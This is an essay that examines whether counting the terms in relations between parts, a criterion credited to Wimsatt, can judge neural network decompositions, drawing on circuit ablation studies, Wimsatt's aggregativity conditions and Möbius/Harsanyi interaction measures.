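# Counting terms in explanatory relations: Wimsatt's criterion as a test of neural network decompositions

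## Circuits, features and the question of when they explain a network

Mechanistic interpretability is a field of AI research that explains a trained neural network by dividing it into parts and saying how the parts produce its behaviour. It is needed because engineers choose only the architecture and the training procedure, while training sets the millions or billions of numbers that determine what the network does. Researchers can record every one of these numbers, as Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) point out in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, so the main obstacle to a theory is complexity rather than opacity.

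A decomposition divides a network into parts and states how the parts interact. Any usable decomposition leaves out most of the network's numbers, so someone must judge whether what remains is enough to explain the network. One possible test comes from the philosophy of science. Its users credit the philosopher William Wimsatt with the criterion that reductionist explanations need only relations between two or three things, while holistic ones need relations among many.

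### What a network is made of

A neural network takes in numbers, transforms them in a series of steps called layers, and outputs numbers. A weight is a number, fixed once training ends, that sets how much one quantity inside the network contributes to another. An activation is a number that the network computes anew for each input. A neuron is a unit with one activation. It multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds up the results, and passes the total through a simple function, such as one that turns negative totals into zero.

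Most language models use an architecture called the transformer. It cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a long list of activations for each token's position. This list, the residual stream, is a running sum. Every layer takes the sum as its input and adds something to it, in two ways. Attention heads move information between positions: a head weights the positions in the text and adds a mixture of what it finds there. Blocks of neurons, known as MLPs, work on each position separately. Leaving out a rescaling step, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write the sum after layer ℓ as

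h_ℓ(x) = h₀(x) + Σ_{k=1…ℓ} [ Attn_k(h_{k−1}(x)) + MLP_k(h′_k(x)) ]

Here x is the input text, h₀ is the starting list for its tokens, and h′_k is the sum after the attention heads of layer k have added to it. The network converts the last sum into a score for every possible next token.

Transformers suit this kind of analysis largely because the formula is a sum, so one can list what each head and each MLP contributed. But each component computes its contribution from the sum up to that point. Changing an early head therefore changes what the later ones add.

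Many neurons respond to several seemingly unrelated things, which makes them less suitable as the parts of an explanation than they first appear. One neuron in the image network InceptionV1, for example, responded both to cat faces and to the fronts of cars. Attention heads have the same problem, according to *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025), and whole layers seem too coarse. So researchers often work with features instead. A feature is a direction or pattern in the activations (a particular mix of neuron activity) that researchers take to represent one property of the input.

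The usual explanation for neurons that respond to unrelated things is superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more features than it has dimensions, where each dimension is one entry in its list of activations. The feature directions must then overlap slightly, so each neuron takes part in many features. To separate the features, researchers train a second network, such as a sparse autoencoder, to rewrite each activation pattern as a sum of a few features from a very large set.

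Superposition is still a hypothesis for large language models. Barez and colleagues cite work in which neurons came to respond to several things even though there were enough neurons for every feature to have its own. Cammarata goes much further in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay of October 2026. He returns to InceptionV1 and attributes the difficulty of interpreting its neurons to flaws in its architecture and weak tools. He reports that with ordinary architectural improvements, 99–100% of the neurons in its last layer become easy to interpret. He offers this as a working hypothesis. *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026) reports that Chris Potts of Stanford has called it little more than a hunch. The dispute affects any attempt to count relations between parts, because a network might have short relations between its features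 and long ones between its neurons, or the reverse.

### A circuit claim and its test

A circuit is a subset of a network's parts and connections that a researcher claims produces one behaviour. Sharkey and colleagues describe the work as three steps: break the network down, form hypotheses about what the parts do and how they interact, and test the hypotheses.

In an invented example, a small language model continues "The keys on the table" with "are" rather than "is". A researcher defines the behaviour measure as the score for "are" minus the score for "is", which averages 4.0 over many sentences with plural subjects. She claims that attention head A carries information from "keys" to the end of the text, namely that the subject is plural, and that a group of neurons B in a later layer responds by raising the score for "are".

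She tests the claim by ablation, which means replacing a part's activity with a fixed or unrelated value and seeing what changes. The replacement value, called the baseline, is here the part's average activity over an even mixture of singular and plural sentences, so it carries no information about grammatical number.

| Activity replaced by the baseline | Behaviour measure |
|---|---|
| None | 4.0 |
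| Head A | 0.6 |
| Neurons B | 0.6 |
| Head A and neurons B | 0.6 |
| A head picked at random | 4.0 |
| Everything except A and B | 3.4 |

The results support the claim. Removing A and B together does no more damage than removing either one, as expected if A works only through B and B depends wholly on A. Barez and colleagues give two scores for results like these. The necessity score is the share of the behaviour that disappears when the circuit is removed, 1 − 0.6/4.0 = 0.85. The sufficiency score is the share that remains when only the circuit is left, 3.4/4.0 = 0.85.

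Real circuits can be this small. In a two-layer transformer without MLPs, one head passes each token's identity to the next position, and a second head uses that to find what followed the current token last time, so the model continues A B C A B with C. Most circuits are bigger. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (Geng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses published circuits as reference points, including one with 24 connections for completing the documentation of a Python function and one with 963 for predicting the name of a sentence's indirect object.

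### Three meanings of "enough"

Suppose the researcher says that A and B are enough to explain the choice of "are". She may mean that the circuit reproduces the behaviour, so the network still prefers "are" when everything else is held at the baseline. How closely a circuit or explanation reproduces the network's own behaviour is called faithfulness. She may also mean that her account predicts what will happen when somebody interferes with the network in a way she has not tried, or that a person can understand the account.

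An explanation can be faithful to a network without helping people understand it, and it can be easy to follow but wrong. A complete copy of the network, for example, reproduces its behaviour perfectly but makes it no easier to understand. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that a faithful circuit can also be too large to understand, and 963 connections must be near that point for most people. Barez and colleagues propose measuring understanding directly by showing people an explanation, asking them to predict the network's behaviour on new inputs, and comparing their predictions with those of people who have not seen the explanation.

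Prediction is the meaning that matters most for judging a decomposition. A decomposition is *sufficient* if it predicts the behaviour within a stated error, including under interventions that were not used to find it. This is close to how Sharkey and colleagues define understanding a network's decision-making, as the ability to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, "even on arbitrary inputs", or to reach some other practical goal. This standard is considerably stricter than the sufficiency score above, which tests only whether the circuit alone reproduces the behaviour.

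The invented circuit reproduces the behaviour fairly well but gives badly wrong predictions for two simple interventions, which shows why reproduction is too weak a test. Its score of 0.85 came from replacing everything outside A and B at once. Suppose the researcher replaces only one outside head, D, and leaves the rest of the network running. Her account gives D no role, so the measure should stay near 4.0, but it drops to 2.0. When she replaces another outside head, E, instead, the measure rises to 5.4. Head D had been adding 2.0 to the preference for "are" and head E had been subtracting 1.4, so replacing both together hid most of the effect of each.

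A reproduction score can also rank a circuit above one that gives the right answer more often. Geng and colleagues studied this problem in real networks, using pairs of circuits of equal size. They replaced the signals outside each circuit with activations from other prompts, then scored the circuit by how close its output probabilities came to the intact network's. They then checked how often each circuit gave the right answer on new prompts. On three of the four tasks, they counted the intact network's answer as right, even when it was mistaken. Among circuits from four automatic search methods, the circuit that was right less often got the better score in 13.2% to 24.4% of pairs, depending on the method.

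Their explanation is that replacing the outside signals also changes the inputs to the parts one has kept, so a circuit can score well because it copes with odd inputs. To test this, they restored some of the intact network's signals in 100 selected cases where the wrong preference had persisted, and the preference reversed in 96. The choice of baseline also matters a great deal. On a task about comparing years, the rate of wrong preferences among circuits they had made by editing a published one was 4.4% when the outside signals were replaced with activations from other prompts and 53.4% when they were replaced with zeros.

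Some of these reversals may be unimportant, since a tiny change in probabilities can flip an answer that was nearly a tie. Both measures also assess some kind of reproduction, so the experiment cannot show which circuit is the network's real mechanism. It does suggest that a good score is an unreliable guide even to how the same circuit will answer new prompts.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) describes a different kind of failure. These autoencoders translate a network's internal state into a sentence and then rebuild the state from that sentence. If someone added a false claim about what the state is for, such as that the model is estimating the reader's social class, the reconstruction score would change only as far as the new words altered the rebuilt state. A sentence can therefore be good enough to recover the state and still contain a false claim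 about it. An intervention that tested the claim itself might catch the error.

The definition of sufficiency has problems of its own. Nobody can try every intervention, so a judgment that something is "sufficient" always rests on the ones somebody tried. The permitted error is also a choice, and Barez and colleagues concede that thresholds of this kind may lack any theoretical grounding. Anyone who makes the judgment should at least state which interventions were tried and how much error was permitted, and should fix the permitted error before seeing the results.

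### What the field has and what it lacks

Researchers can now extract millions of features from large models, find circuits automatically, and change a model's behaviour by intervening on what they find. Complete explanations are much rarer. Barez and colleagues write that a circuit is seldom small, necessary and sufficient at once, and that it typically accounts for 60–80% of the variance in the behaviour, though they cite no study for the figure. This is partly because networks often have several routes to the same output. Most methods for finding circuits also explain only the choice of a single token, which is much less than explaining a page of reasoning.

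Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025) similarly conclude in *Unboxing the Black Box* that finding features, finding circuits and untangling neurons each contribute something, but together still fall short of a holistic understanding of a network. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, replying to Cammarata, estimated that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of top models. It is unclear how to measure such a share, but few in the field would call it large.

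Two leading teams have turned away from complete decomposition as their main aim. Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, describe a move at Google DeepMind from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems that bear more directly on safety. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports a similar shift at Anthropic over the past year. He attributes it largely to the urgency of current safety work, so it is only weak evidence that full decomposition is impossible. But it does mean that partial decompositions will be the norm for some time, which makes it important to know when a partial decomposition is enough.

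Researchers have no standard way to decide when circuits or features explain a network. They judge sparse autoencoders by how well they reconstruct activations and circuits by how much of the network's behaviour they recover, and the two kinds of score are not comparable. Barez and colleagues count evaluation among the field's most pressing open problems.

Counting terms looks useful here. A term is one place in a relation, so "A drives B" has two. If head D had raised the score for "are" only while head A was active, the researcher would have needed a relation with three terms, "A and D together raise the score". If relations this short explain a network's behaviour, she can ablate parts singly and in pairs and hope to predict the rest. If the behaviour depends on ten parts acting jointly, she has little chance of finding that out by trial, because a hundred parts form 4,950 pairs but about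 17 trillion sets of ten.

We may not be able to judge when a decomposition is sufficient by counting the terms in the relations between its parts. The relations in the invented circuit were as short as possible, which made the circuit easy to follow, but it still left out heads D and E.

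## What Wimsatt says about parts, wholes and relations

Wimsatt doesn't use the phrase "two- or three-term relations" in *Aggregate, composed, and evolved systems* (2006) or *Reductionism and its heuristics* (2006), two papers on how reductionist research works and where it goes wrong. He has written about the subject since the early 1970s and may have used the phrase elsewhere. But without a passage to quote, it seems safer to treat the count of terms as an interpretation of his views than as something he stated.

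The reading has some basis, because Wimsatt does care how many things a description relates. He calls a property monadic if it belongs to one thing by itself, as mass does. He notes that early theories of a system tend to treat properties as "monadic or of reduced order", with fewer terms than they really have. Where the parts of a system simply add up, the relations between them are absent or "of relatively low order". He does not set a limit of two or three terms in either paper, and he makes these remarks mainly to warn researchers against oversimplifying. A criterion that favours short relations turns his warning into something closer to a recommendation. Such a criterion may still be right, but it needs a separate argument.

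### Descriptions that leave out a term

Wimsatt lists twenty habits that can bias reductionist research. The one closest to the criterion is descriptive localization, which means to "describe a relational property as if it were monadic", or as a relation with fewer terms than it has. His example is fitness, roughly an organism's expected success in surviving and reproducing. Fitness is a relation between an organism and its environment, but biologists often speak of the fitness of an organism, or even of a gene, as if it were a property like weight. Dark moths, for instance, survive better than pale ones on sooty trees and worse on clean ones, so "dark moths are fitter" leaves out a term, the environment.

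The omission is easy to miss because researchers often hold the environment constant. If every tree in the study is sooty, dark moths always do better, and nothing in the data shows that the trees matter. Wimsatt describes an experimenter who varies a system's properties one at a time, keeps its surroundings fixed, and comes away with the impression that the system does not depend on its surroundings, without having tested whether it does.

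A relation can have few terms because the mechanism is simple or because the researcher held the other variables constant. In the invented example of "The keys on the table", the researcher took all her measurements on sentences with plural subjects. "Head D adds 2.0 to the preference for 'are'" looks like a relation with two terms, but it may have a third, the kind of sentence, which she never varied.

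A related mistake is to infer a part's function from what happens when the part is removed. An engine sputters without one of its spark plugs, but nobody would call the plug a "sputter suppressor", as Wimsatt jokes. The plug ignites fuel, which it can do only if other parts deliver and compress the fuel. He points out that even when a part does have the function researchers assign to it, it usually performs that function against a background of activity in other parts. Assigning the function to the part alone omits this background from the relation.

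Wimsatt does not think researchers should give up such methods. Any real system is too complex to study whole, so they have to simplify somewhere, and people who want to explain a system by its parts will naturally simplify its surroundings first. He suggests that one of the best checks is to redraw the system's boundary, repeat the analysis, and compare the results.

### Why early models have short relations

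Wimsatt observes that researchers generally start with models that simplify or ignore higher-order interactions, and add those interactions later. Early models therefore make a system look more like a plain sum of its parts than later ones do. He cites the Human Genome Project, whose supporters began with large claims about what a list of genes would explain. The project then had to include comparisons with other species and studies of development, and its supporters' claims became more modest. He thinks anyone who knew how reductionist research usually goes could have predicted this.

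The main reason for starting simple is that there are fewer equations to solve. Wimsatt adapts a table by the geneticist Richard Lewontin that gives the number of independent equations a biologist must solve together to predict how one gene will evolve. The figures below are for genes that each come in two versions. Each column adds an assumption to those in the columns to its left.

| Number of genes that vary | No simplifying assumption | Eggs and sperm unite at random | Versions of different genes occur independently | Effects of different genes on fitness add up |
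|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| 5 | 527 | 31 | 5 | 1 |
| 10 | 524,799 | 1,023 | 10 | 1 |

The equations also get longer as their number grows. Nobody would start with half a million long equations if one short one might do. But the single equation is appealing because it saves work, and that is no evidence that the genes act independently.

Sometimes the simplification settles the result in advance. Biologists once modelled group selection, in which some groups of organisms do better than others, using assumptions suited to genes and individuals. One of those assumptions amounted to supposing that groups did not exist, so the models showed no significant effect of group selection.

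The choice of what to study can do the same. Mendel studied 7 of 22 traits in his plants, choosing ones that varied little with the environment. Wimsatt suspects that Mendel also unintentionally excluded traits that depend on interactions between genes, which made a theory without such interactions look better than it was. Researchers who look for circuits mostly study behaviours that show up in the choice of a single token, so they could be selecting for short relations in a similar way.

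### When a whole is only the sum of its parts

Wimsatt calls a property of a system aggregative if it does not depend on how the parts fit together. He starts from a formula that gives the property of the whole, P, as a function of the properties of its parts:

P(S) = F( p(s₁), p(s₂), …, p(s_m) )

Here S is the system, s₁ to s_m are its parts, and p(s₁) stands for the relevant properties of the first part. To be aggregative, P must have such a formula and also pass four tests, which amount to taking the system apart and putting it back together in different ways.

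His main illustration is a row of amplifiers. An ideal amplifier multiplies the strength of any signal by a fixed number, its gain. Four of them with gains of 2, 3, 4 and 5, each feeding the next, have a total gain of 120. (The numbers here and below are invented.)

| Condition | Requirement | In the row of amplifiers |
|---|---|---|
| Intersubstitution | Rearranging the parts, or swapping them for equivalent ones, leaves the property unchanged | 5 × 2 × 4 × 3 is still 120 |
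| Size scaling | Adding or removing a part changes only the amount of the property | Without the amplifier of gain 5, the total is 24 |
| Decomposition and reaggregation | Splitting the system into groups and recombining them leaves the property unchanged | (2 × 3) × (4 × 5) is still 120 |
| No cooperative or inhibitory interaction | No part strengthens or weakens another's contribution | Each amplifier has the same gain whatever the others do |

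Mass and a few other conserved quantities, such as energy and electric charge, pass all four tests, but very few other properties do. Volume fails because salt and water take up less room mixed than apart. The stability of a pile of rocks fails because it depends on how the rocks are arranged. Haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in blood, breaks the condition on cooperation because its four subunits take up and release oxygen more efficiently together than they would separately.

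Multiplication may seem to break that condition too, since the effect of doubling one amplifier's gain depends on how strong the others are. Wimsatt accepts it because the quantity of interest is the exponent. People's sense of loudness roughly follows decibels, a logarithmic scale on which the gains add, so amplifiers of about 6, 9.5, 12 and 14 decibels together give about 42. The same four amplifiers therefore interact if one measures total gain directly but act independently if one measures it in decibels, so anyone who counts terms has to say which scale they are using.

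The amplifiers also pass the tests only because they are connected in series. Suppose the signal feeds two branches of two amplifiers each, and the outputs of the branches are added. With gains of 2 and 3 in one branch and 4 and 5 in the other, the total is 2 × 3 + 4 × 5 = 26. Swapping the 3 and the 4 reduces it to 2 × 4 + 3 × 5 = 23. Swapping the two amplifiers within a branch, or exchanging whole branches, still leaves the total unchanged, but it now matters which amplifiers share a branch. Wimsatt makes this point with three networks that mix series and parallel connections. The series arrangement was itself a constraint on organisation, which is easy to overlook because people usually connect amplifiers that way.

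Even when real amplifiers are connected in a row, their order can affect the output, because they fail to respond to very weak signals and run out of power on strong ones. For example, amplifier A might have a gain of 10 and a maximum output of 5 volts, while amplifier B has a gain of 2 and a much higher maximum. A 0.1-volt signal comes out at 2 volts in either order. A 1-volt signal comes out at 10 volts if A is first, but at only 5 volts if A is last. Somebody who tested only small signals would wrongly conclude that the order never mattered.

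Wimsatt calls the appearance of widespread aggregativity a "chimera" that usually comes from conditions people have held constant or idealised away, and then forgotten. He still allows for partial or approximate aggregativity. He suggests stating a tolerance, so that a property counts as aggregative if the rearrangements change it by less than some chosen amount. The row of real amplifiers would then pass within a stated range of signals, which is a more useful result than a yes or no. The tolerance resembles the permitted error in the definition of a sufficient decomposition.

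### Why the form of an equation is not enough

It would be convenient to read aggregativity off a formula. Wimsatt shows that this can fail, using two formulas by the biologist Richard Levins for the fitness of an organism that lives in several environments. In both, p₁ is the share of the first environment in the whole and W₁ is the organism's fitness there:

W_fine = p₁W₁ + p₂W₂ + …

W_coarse = W₁^p₁ × W₂^p₂ × …

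The fine-grained formula applies to patches so small that the organism experiences only their average. The coarse-grained one applies to large patches that the organism has to survive one after another. If half the world gives a fitness of 1 and the other half 0.25, the fine-grained formula gives 0.625 and the coarse-grained one 0.5.

Fitness must depend on how the patches are arranged, even though both formulas look aggregative. One is a sum, the other is a product, and neither includes the order of the patches. If order made no difference, many small patches could be grouped into a few large ones without changing the organism's fitness, and the two formulas would have to agree, but they do not. Wimsatt traces the contradiction to approximations that Levins used in deriving the formulas and that no longer appear in the final equations.

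He imagines ground laid out like a chessboard, with the air at 0°C over half the squares and 50°C over the others. A fruit fly can cross squares 10 millimetres wide without harm, but squares 10 metres wide would kill it or come close. A water buffalo can cross the 10-metre squares safely but is in danger when they are 10 kilometres wide. Which formula fits depends on the size of the patches relative to the animal, which neither formula includes. Someone who counts terms in a neural network's equations has the same problem if the equations rest on an approximation, because the count omits the terms that were removed.

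### The same system, cut differently

A property can be aggregative for one way of dividing a system into parts and not for another. Wimsatt's longest example comes from genetics. Two populations have the same two genes on the same chromosome. In each population, half the copies of the first gene are version A and half are a, and half the copies of the second are B and half are b. In one population, every chromosome carries either A with B or a with b. In the other, all four combinations are equally common. The gene frequencies are identical, but the two populations will produce different eggs and sperm, so predicting these requires the frequencies of whole chromosomes. Even chromosomes do not pass all the tests, but they come closer than genes, so they are the better parts for this question.

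This suggests searching for parts by trying different divisions and preferring the ones that come nearest to aggregativity. Wimsatt thinks that scientists already do this, "decomposing, cutting, pasting, and adjusting" until the conditions hold as well as possible. He considers it reasonable, since such parts give simpler theories that depend less on context. The danger is that researchers then start to regard the parts they have found as the natural ones, and the system as nothing but those parts, even though a division that works well for one question may be wrong for another.

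Sparse autoencoders do something similar by design, so an activation pattern then looks like a sum of features partly because of how the search was done. Finding the same features by another method would be reassuring. Wimsatt (1994), in *The Ontology of Complex Systems*, calls a thing robust if people can detect, measure or derive it by several independent means, and he uses robustness as his main test of what is real.

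The ways of looking have to be independent. Wimsatt discusses the mesosome, which microscopists once took for a part of the bacterial cell. It appeared under a variety of treatments, which was evidence that it was real. But its size and number varied with the method of preparation in ways that made no sense for a real part of a cell, and by the mid-1980s biologists knew how to produce or avoid it. Most now regard it as an artefact of preparation. Similarly, two autoencoders that share a training objective might agree on a feature because of that objective, rather than because the feature is real.

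### Systems without obvious parts

Wimsatt adopts a division of complex systems into three kinds from Levins, whose ideas prompted much of this work. In an aggregate system, the properties of the whole are statistics of the parts, such as an average. In a composed system, like an engineer's circuit, the behaviour of the whole depends on how the parts connect, but one can learn everything about each part by studying it alone. In an evolved system, the parts have developed together and are "not even obviously separable", so it may be hard to decide what the parts are.

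Circuit research in neural networks borrows its name and much of its method from composed systems. But the parts of a trained network took shape together during training, which makes it more like an evolved system in one important respect. Studying a head or a feature in isolation may so reveal less than studying a resistor in isolation. The comparison with evolved systems has limits, because researchers can record every quantity in a network and rerun it from the same starting point, which biologists cannot do with an organism.

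Wimsatt studies evolved systems by dividing the same system in several partial ways, each picking out different parts, and tracing the causes that run between them. He calls these partial views perspectives. In the 1994 paper he also describes "causal thickets", systems whose causes are so richly connected that no set of levels or perspectives captures their organisation. He suspects that much of psychology and social science deals with them. A thicket is probably the nearest thing in his work to a system that needs relations among many things, but a system can be densely connected even if every relation in it has only two terms.

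The social scientist Herbert Simon offers a more hopeful idea in *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962). He calls a system nearly decomposable if the interactions within its subsystems are much stronger than those between them. His example is the flow of heat in a building with well-insulated rooms, each divided into cubicles by thin partitions. The cubicles in each room reach about the same temperature within hours, but the whole building takes days to even out. One can therefore study each room over a short period as if the others did not exist, and represent each room by its average temperature alone over a longer period.

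Near-decomposability is about how strongly things interact, whereas the criterion is about how many things each interaction involves. The cubicles within a room might affect one another in complicated ways, ten at a time, and the building would still be nearly decomposable if the walls between the rooms were thick enough. Conversely, every relation in a system might have only two terms and still be too strong for anyone to divide the system cleanly. Someone judging a decomposition would want to know both the strength of the interactions and the number of terms, but counting terms gives only the second.

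Wimsatt treats near-decomposability as a working assumption behind most reductionist research. Scientists break a system into parts, study each part separately, and combine the results to explain the whole. The assumption may be false for a particular system, and researchers may miss this if they studied the parts under different conditions. Results that hold for each part alone may not hold when the parts work together.

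Simon thought reductionism could be true despite such difficulties. He wrote that a reductionist in principle may also be a "pragmatic holist". The parts and their laws may fix everything a system does, even if nobody can work out the behaviour of the whole from them. On this view, holism is a response to the limits of human calculation, and the number of terms people can handle would be one of those limits. This is a more plausible motive for the criterion than any claim about what reduction means.

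### Reduction, emergence and the limit of three

Wimsatt defines a reductive explanation as one that accounts for a system's behaviour by a mechanism, in terms of the properties of the system's parts and their interactions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reductionism in Biology* describes reduction more broadly, as deducing or explaining what belongs to one domain of science from another, typically one that deals with lower levels of organisation. Neither account limits how many parts may interact.

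One of Wimsatt's own examples goes past three terms. An electronic oscillator needs a coil, a capacitor and a resistor in a closed circuit with a source of voltage. None of these parts oscillates alone, and they do so together only if someone connects them properly. He regards the account of how they do it as reductive even by strict standards, because engineers can derive the frequency from the properties of the parts. In the simplest such circuit, with the parts in series, a jolt makes the current swing back and forth only if

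R < 2√(L/C)

where R is the resistance, L the inductance of the coil and C the capacitance. Whether the circuit oscillates therefore depends jointly on three parts, which makes a relation of four terms. No two of the three quantities settle the matter. A strict limit of three terms would make this textbook case of reductive explanation holistic.

The oscillator is also an example of emergence, which Wimsatt defines as the failure of at least one of the four conditions for aggregativity. A property is emergent if it depends on how the parts fit together. By this definition, emergence is extremely common and not mysterious, since a mechanism can explain an emergent property completely. Wimsatt also expects scientists to find more emergence as their models improve and include more interactions. Earlier philosophers of science expected the opposite, because they thought a property was emergent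 only until somebody explained it.

Wimsatt admits that some philosophers will find this notion of emergence too weak, but his argument about reduction does not depend on the word "emergence". He holds that an aggregative property is almost trivially easy to explain by its parts, but he denies the converse. A system can be entirely explicable by its parts without being a simple sum of them or having relations of low order. He thinks that people who know little about a system easily confuse being explicable by parts with being aggregative, and that this confusion is one source of claims such as "organisms are nothing but bags of genes".

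The criterion's limit of three terms is looser than Wimsatt's test for an aggregative property and considerably stricter than his test for a reductive explanation. A strictly aggregative property needs only two-term relations, each between a single part and the whole. A third term allows two parts to act jointly, although any such pair breaks the condition against cooperation and inhibition. Wimsatt's definition of reductive explanation allows any number of parts to act jointly.

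Wimsatt's looser use of "reductionistic" gives the criterion some support. He describes the divisions that come nearest to aggregativity as "maximally reductionistic". In the paper on heuristics, he says that accounts of the gene became less reductionistic as they became more detailed about mechanisms and context. In this usage, a theory is less reductionistic the more its parts interact. This is the best textual basis for counting terms, but it supports a sliding scale rather than a cutoff at three.

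The case is weaker for the other half of the criterion, that holistic explanations need relations among many things. Wimsatt wrote in 1994 that one can be "a reductionist and a holist too". As a reductionist he wants to learn as much as possible about higher levels from lower ones, and as a holist he is tempted to do the reverse. For instance, natural selection acting on whole organisms helps explain why their parts are arranged as they are. This kind of holism concerns the direction of an explanation, and an explanation that runs from the whole to a part could easily have only two terms.

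Wimsatt gives most weight to prediction when he discusses how scientists decide that they have found the right parts. In 1902 and 1903, Theodor Boveri and Walter Sutton proposed that Mendel's hereditary factors lie on chromosomes. The historian and philosopher Lindley Darden later listed ten ways in which factors and chromosomes correspond. Only three of the ten could have supported the proposal at the time. Most of the others were predictions, some from chromosomes to factors and some from factors to chromosomes. For example, organisms have many more traits than chromosomes, so some traits should be inherited together, contrary to Mendel's rule that they assort independently. Wimsatt found another 43 predictions from the same research by the early 1920s.

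Each time one of these predictions came true, Boveri and Sutton's proposal would have better met the definition of a sufficient decomposition, because the confirming observations were not among those that had suggested it. Nobody needed to count the terms in the proposal's relations to see this. A count might have helped earlier, when the geneticists were choosing which parts to look for and most of the predictions were untested.

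## Turning the number of terms into a measurable quantity

The criterion concerns the number of terms in a relation, which is easy to confuse with the number of parts or relations in a system. Suppose 10,000 neurons each add some amount to a score, and no neuron affects what another adds. A full account of the score would be very long, but every relation in it would have only two terms, one neuron and the score. Now suppose five neurons raise the score only when all five are active. One sentence can describe this, but the relation has six terms, the five neurons and the score.

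The order of an interaction is the number of parts whose joint effect does not split into effects of fewer parts. The 10,000 contributions all have order one, and the condition on five neurons has order five. An interaction of order k is a relation of k + 1 terms, because the behaviour is a term too. The criterion's two- and three-term relations are therefore the effects of single parts and of pairs. Applying the criterion means measuring how much of the behaviour these effects account for.

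### Measuring a joint effect

Let v(S) denote the behaviour measure when the parts in the set S are intact and all the others are at the baseline. If S contains every part, the network is running normally. A network with n parts has 2ⁿ possible sets S. The results depend on the researcher's choice of parts and baseline, but the arithmetic is the same for any choice.

The effect of part A alone is v(A) − v(∅), where ∅ is the empty set, with every part at the baseline. The joint effect of A and B is what they achieve together beyond the sum of their separate effects:

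a(AB) = v(AB) − v(A) − v(B) + v(∅)

The general formula, which mathematicians call the Möbius transform, is

a(S) = Σ_{T ⊆ S} (−1)^{|S|−|T|} v(T)

The sum runs over every subset T of S, including the empty set and S itself. |S| is the number of parts in S, so a subset that lacks an odd number of them gets a minus sign.

These effects add up to the behaviour exactly:

v(S) = Σ_{T ⊆ S} a(T)

This is because, when each a(T) is replaced by its formula, the value for every proper subset of S appears equally often with a plus sign and a minus sign, so it cancels and only v(S) is left. Every network therefore has an expansion of this kind, however it works. The important question is whether the effects of large sets are small enough to ignore.

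The invented network that completes "The keys on the table" is a convenient example. Assume that no parts matter except heads A, D and E and the neurons B. Then one formula fits all the researcher's measurements:

v = 3.4·A·B + 2.0·D − 1.4·E

Each letter is 1 if that part is intact and 0 if it is at the baseline. The highest order in the formula is two, so single parts and pairs are enough here. The effects of D and E, which the researcher left out, have order one.

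The term 3.4·A·B is a joint effect because neither A nor B affects the score without the other. This is so even though A acts only on B, and B acts on the score, so each link in the chain has just two terms. By the same reasoning, a chain of five parts, each useless without the rest, has order five. Showing that the individual links have only two terms requires measuring the activity of the intermediate parts as well as the final behaviour.

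The economist John Harsanyi used the formula in 1963 for games in which players form coalitions, and a(S) is often called a Harsanyi dividend. Fumagalli, Muschalik and colleagues (2024), in *Unifying Feature-Based Explanations with Functional ANOVA and Cooperative Game Theory*, describe it as the contribution of a group that no smaller group within it can account for. In 1964 the mathematician Gian-Carlo Rota proved a general theorem about inverting sums of this type, which implies that only one set of effects a(S) adds up to a given v. *Where We Have Arrived in Proving the Emergence of Sparse Symbolic Concepts* (2023) defines an interaction in a trained network as a Harsanyi dividend, with parts of the input as the players.

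Jansma (2024), in *A Mereological Approach to Higher-Order Structure in Complex Systems*, connects the theorem to mereology, the study of parts and wholes, which is close to Wimsatt's subject. Jansma shows that the theorem determines the interactions in a system once someone has decided how the system divides into parts and which parts contain which. Definitions of interaction from genetics, physics and game theory are then the same calculation applied to different divisions. He also calls theories "reductionistic" if they use only the bottom of the ordering, where the smallest sets are.

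This comes closest to stating the criterion mathematically, but it doesn't support a limit of three terms. In Jansma's example of two genes that affect a person's height, the reductionistic theory includes only the separate effect of each gene and leaves out their interaction. That is closer to Wimsatt's idea of an aggregative property. The theorem gives no reason to stop at order two.

### Four small examples

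The effects of heads D and E are additive. With A and B at the baseline, v(∅) is 0, v(D) is 2.0, v(E) is −1.4 and v(DE) is 0.6. Their joint effect is 0.6 − 2.0 + 1.4 + 0 = 0.

Next, suppose the measure is 1 when all three parts are intact and 0 otherwise, as in a three-way AND. Then all the effects are 0 except a(ABC), which is 1.

The third example is an OR, where either of two parts is enough and each is a backup for the other. v(A), v(B) and v(AB) are all 1, so a(A) = 1, a(B) = 1 and a(AB) = 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1. The negative joint effect indicates redundancy, because the second part adds nothing once the first is there. If someone removed one part at a time from the intact network, the measure would stay at 1 both times, and neither part would seem to matter. Since networks often have several routes to the same output, this case is likely to come up.

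The last example is a three-way XOR, in which the measure is 1 if an odd number of the three parts are intact and 0 otherwise. Each single part has an effect of 1, and each pair has an effect of 0 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −2. The effect of all three together is v(ABC) minus the values for the three pairs, plus the values for the three single parts, minus v(∅), or 1 − 0 + 3 − 0 = 4. The effects grow in magnitude as the order rises, although the measure stays between 0 and 1. With ten parts, the joint effect of all ten would be −512. A large joint effect therefore doesn't always mean a large change in behaviour, because other effects may cancel most of it.

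Many tools report one importance score for each part, which hides the order completely. A common score is the Shapley value, which divides each joint effect equally among the parts involved. Every part gets 1/3 in the three-way AND, and 1 − 2 + 4/3 = 1/3 in the XOR. Three independent parts that each add 1/3 also get the same scores. A ranked list of important heads therefore does not show how many terms an explanation needs.

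### A second way to expand the same numbers

A Möbius effect is what a group adds when every other part is at the baseline. A language model with nearly all its parts ablated is in a very unusual state, so one might prefer to average over different settings of the other parts.

For this purpose, code an intact part as +1 and a part at the baseline as −1, and write σ_i for the code of part i. The Fourier expansion, also known as the Walsh–Hadamard expansion, is

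v = Σ_S b(S) · Π_{i∈S} σ_i

b(S) = (1/2ⁿ) Σ_T (−1)^{|S∖T|} v(T)

Π is the product over the parts in S. T now runs over all 2ⁿ settings of the network, and |S∖T| is the number of parts in S that are missing from T. The coefficient b(∅) is the average of the measure over all settings, and b(A) is half the average change in the measure when A goes from baseline to intact.

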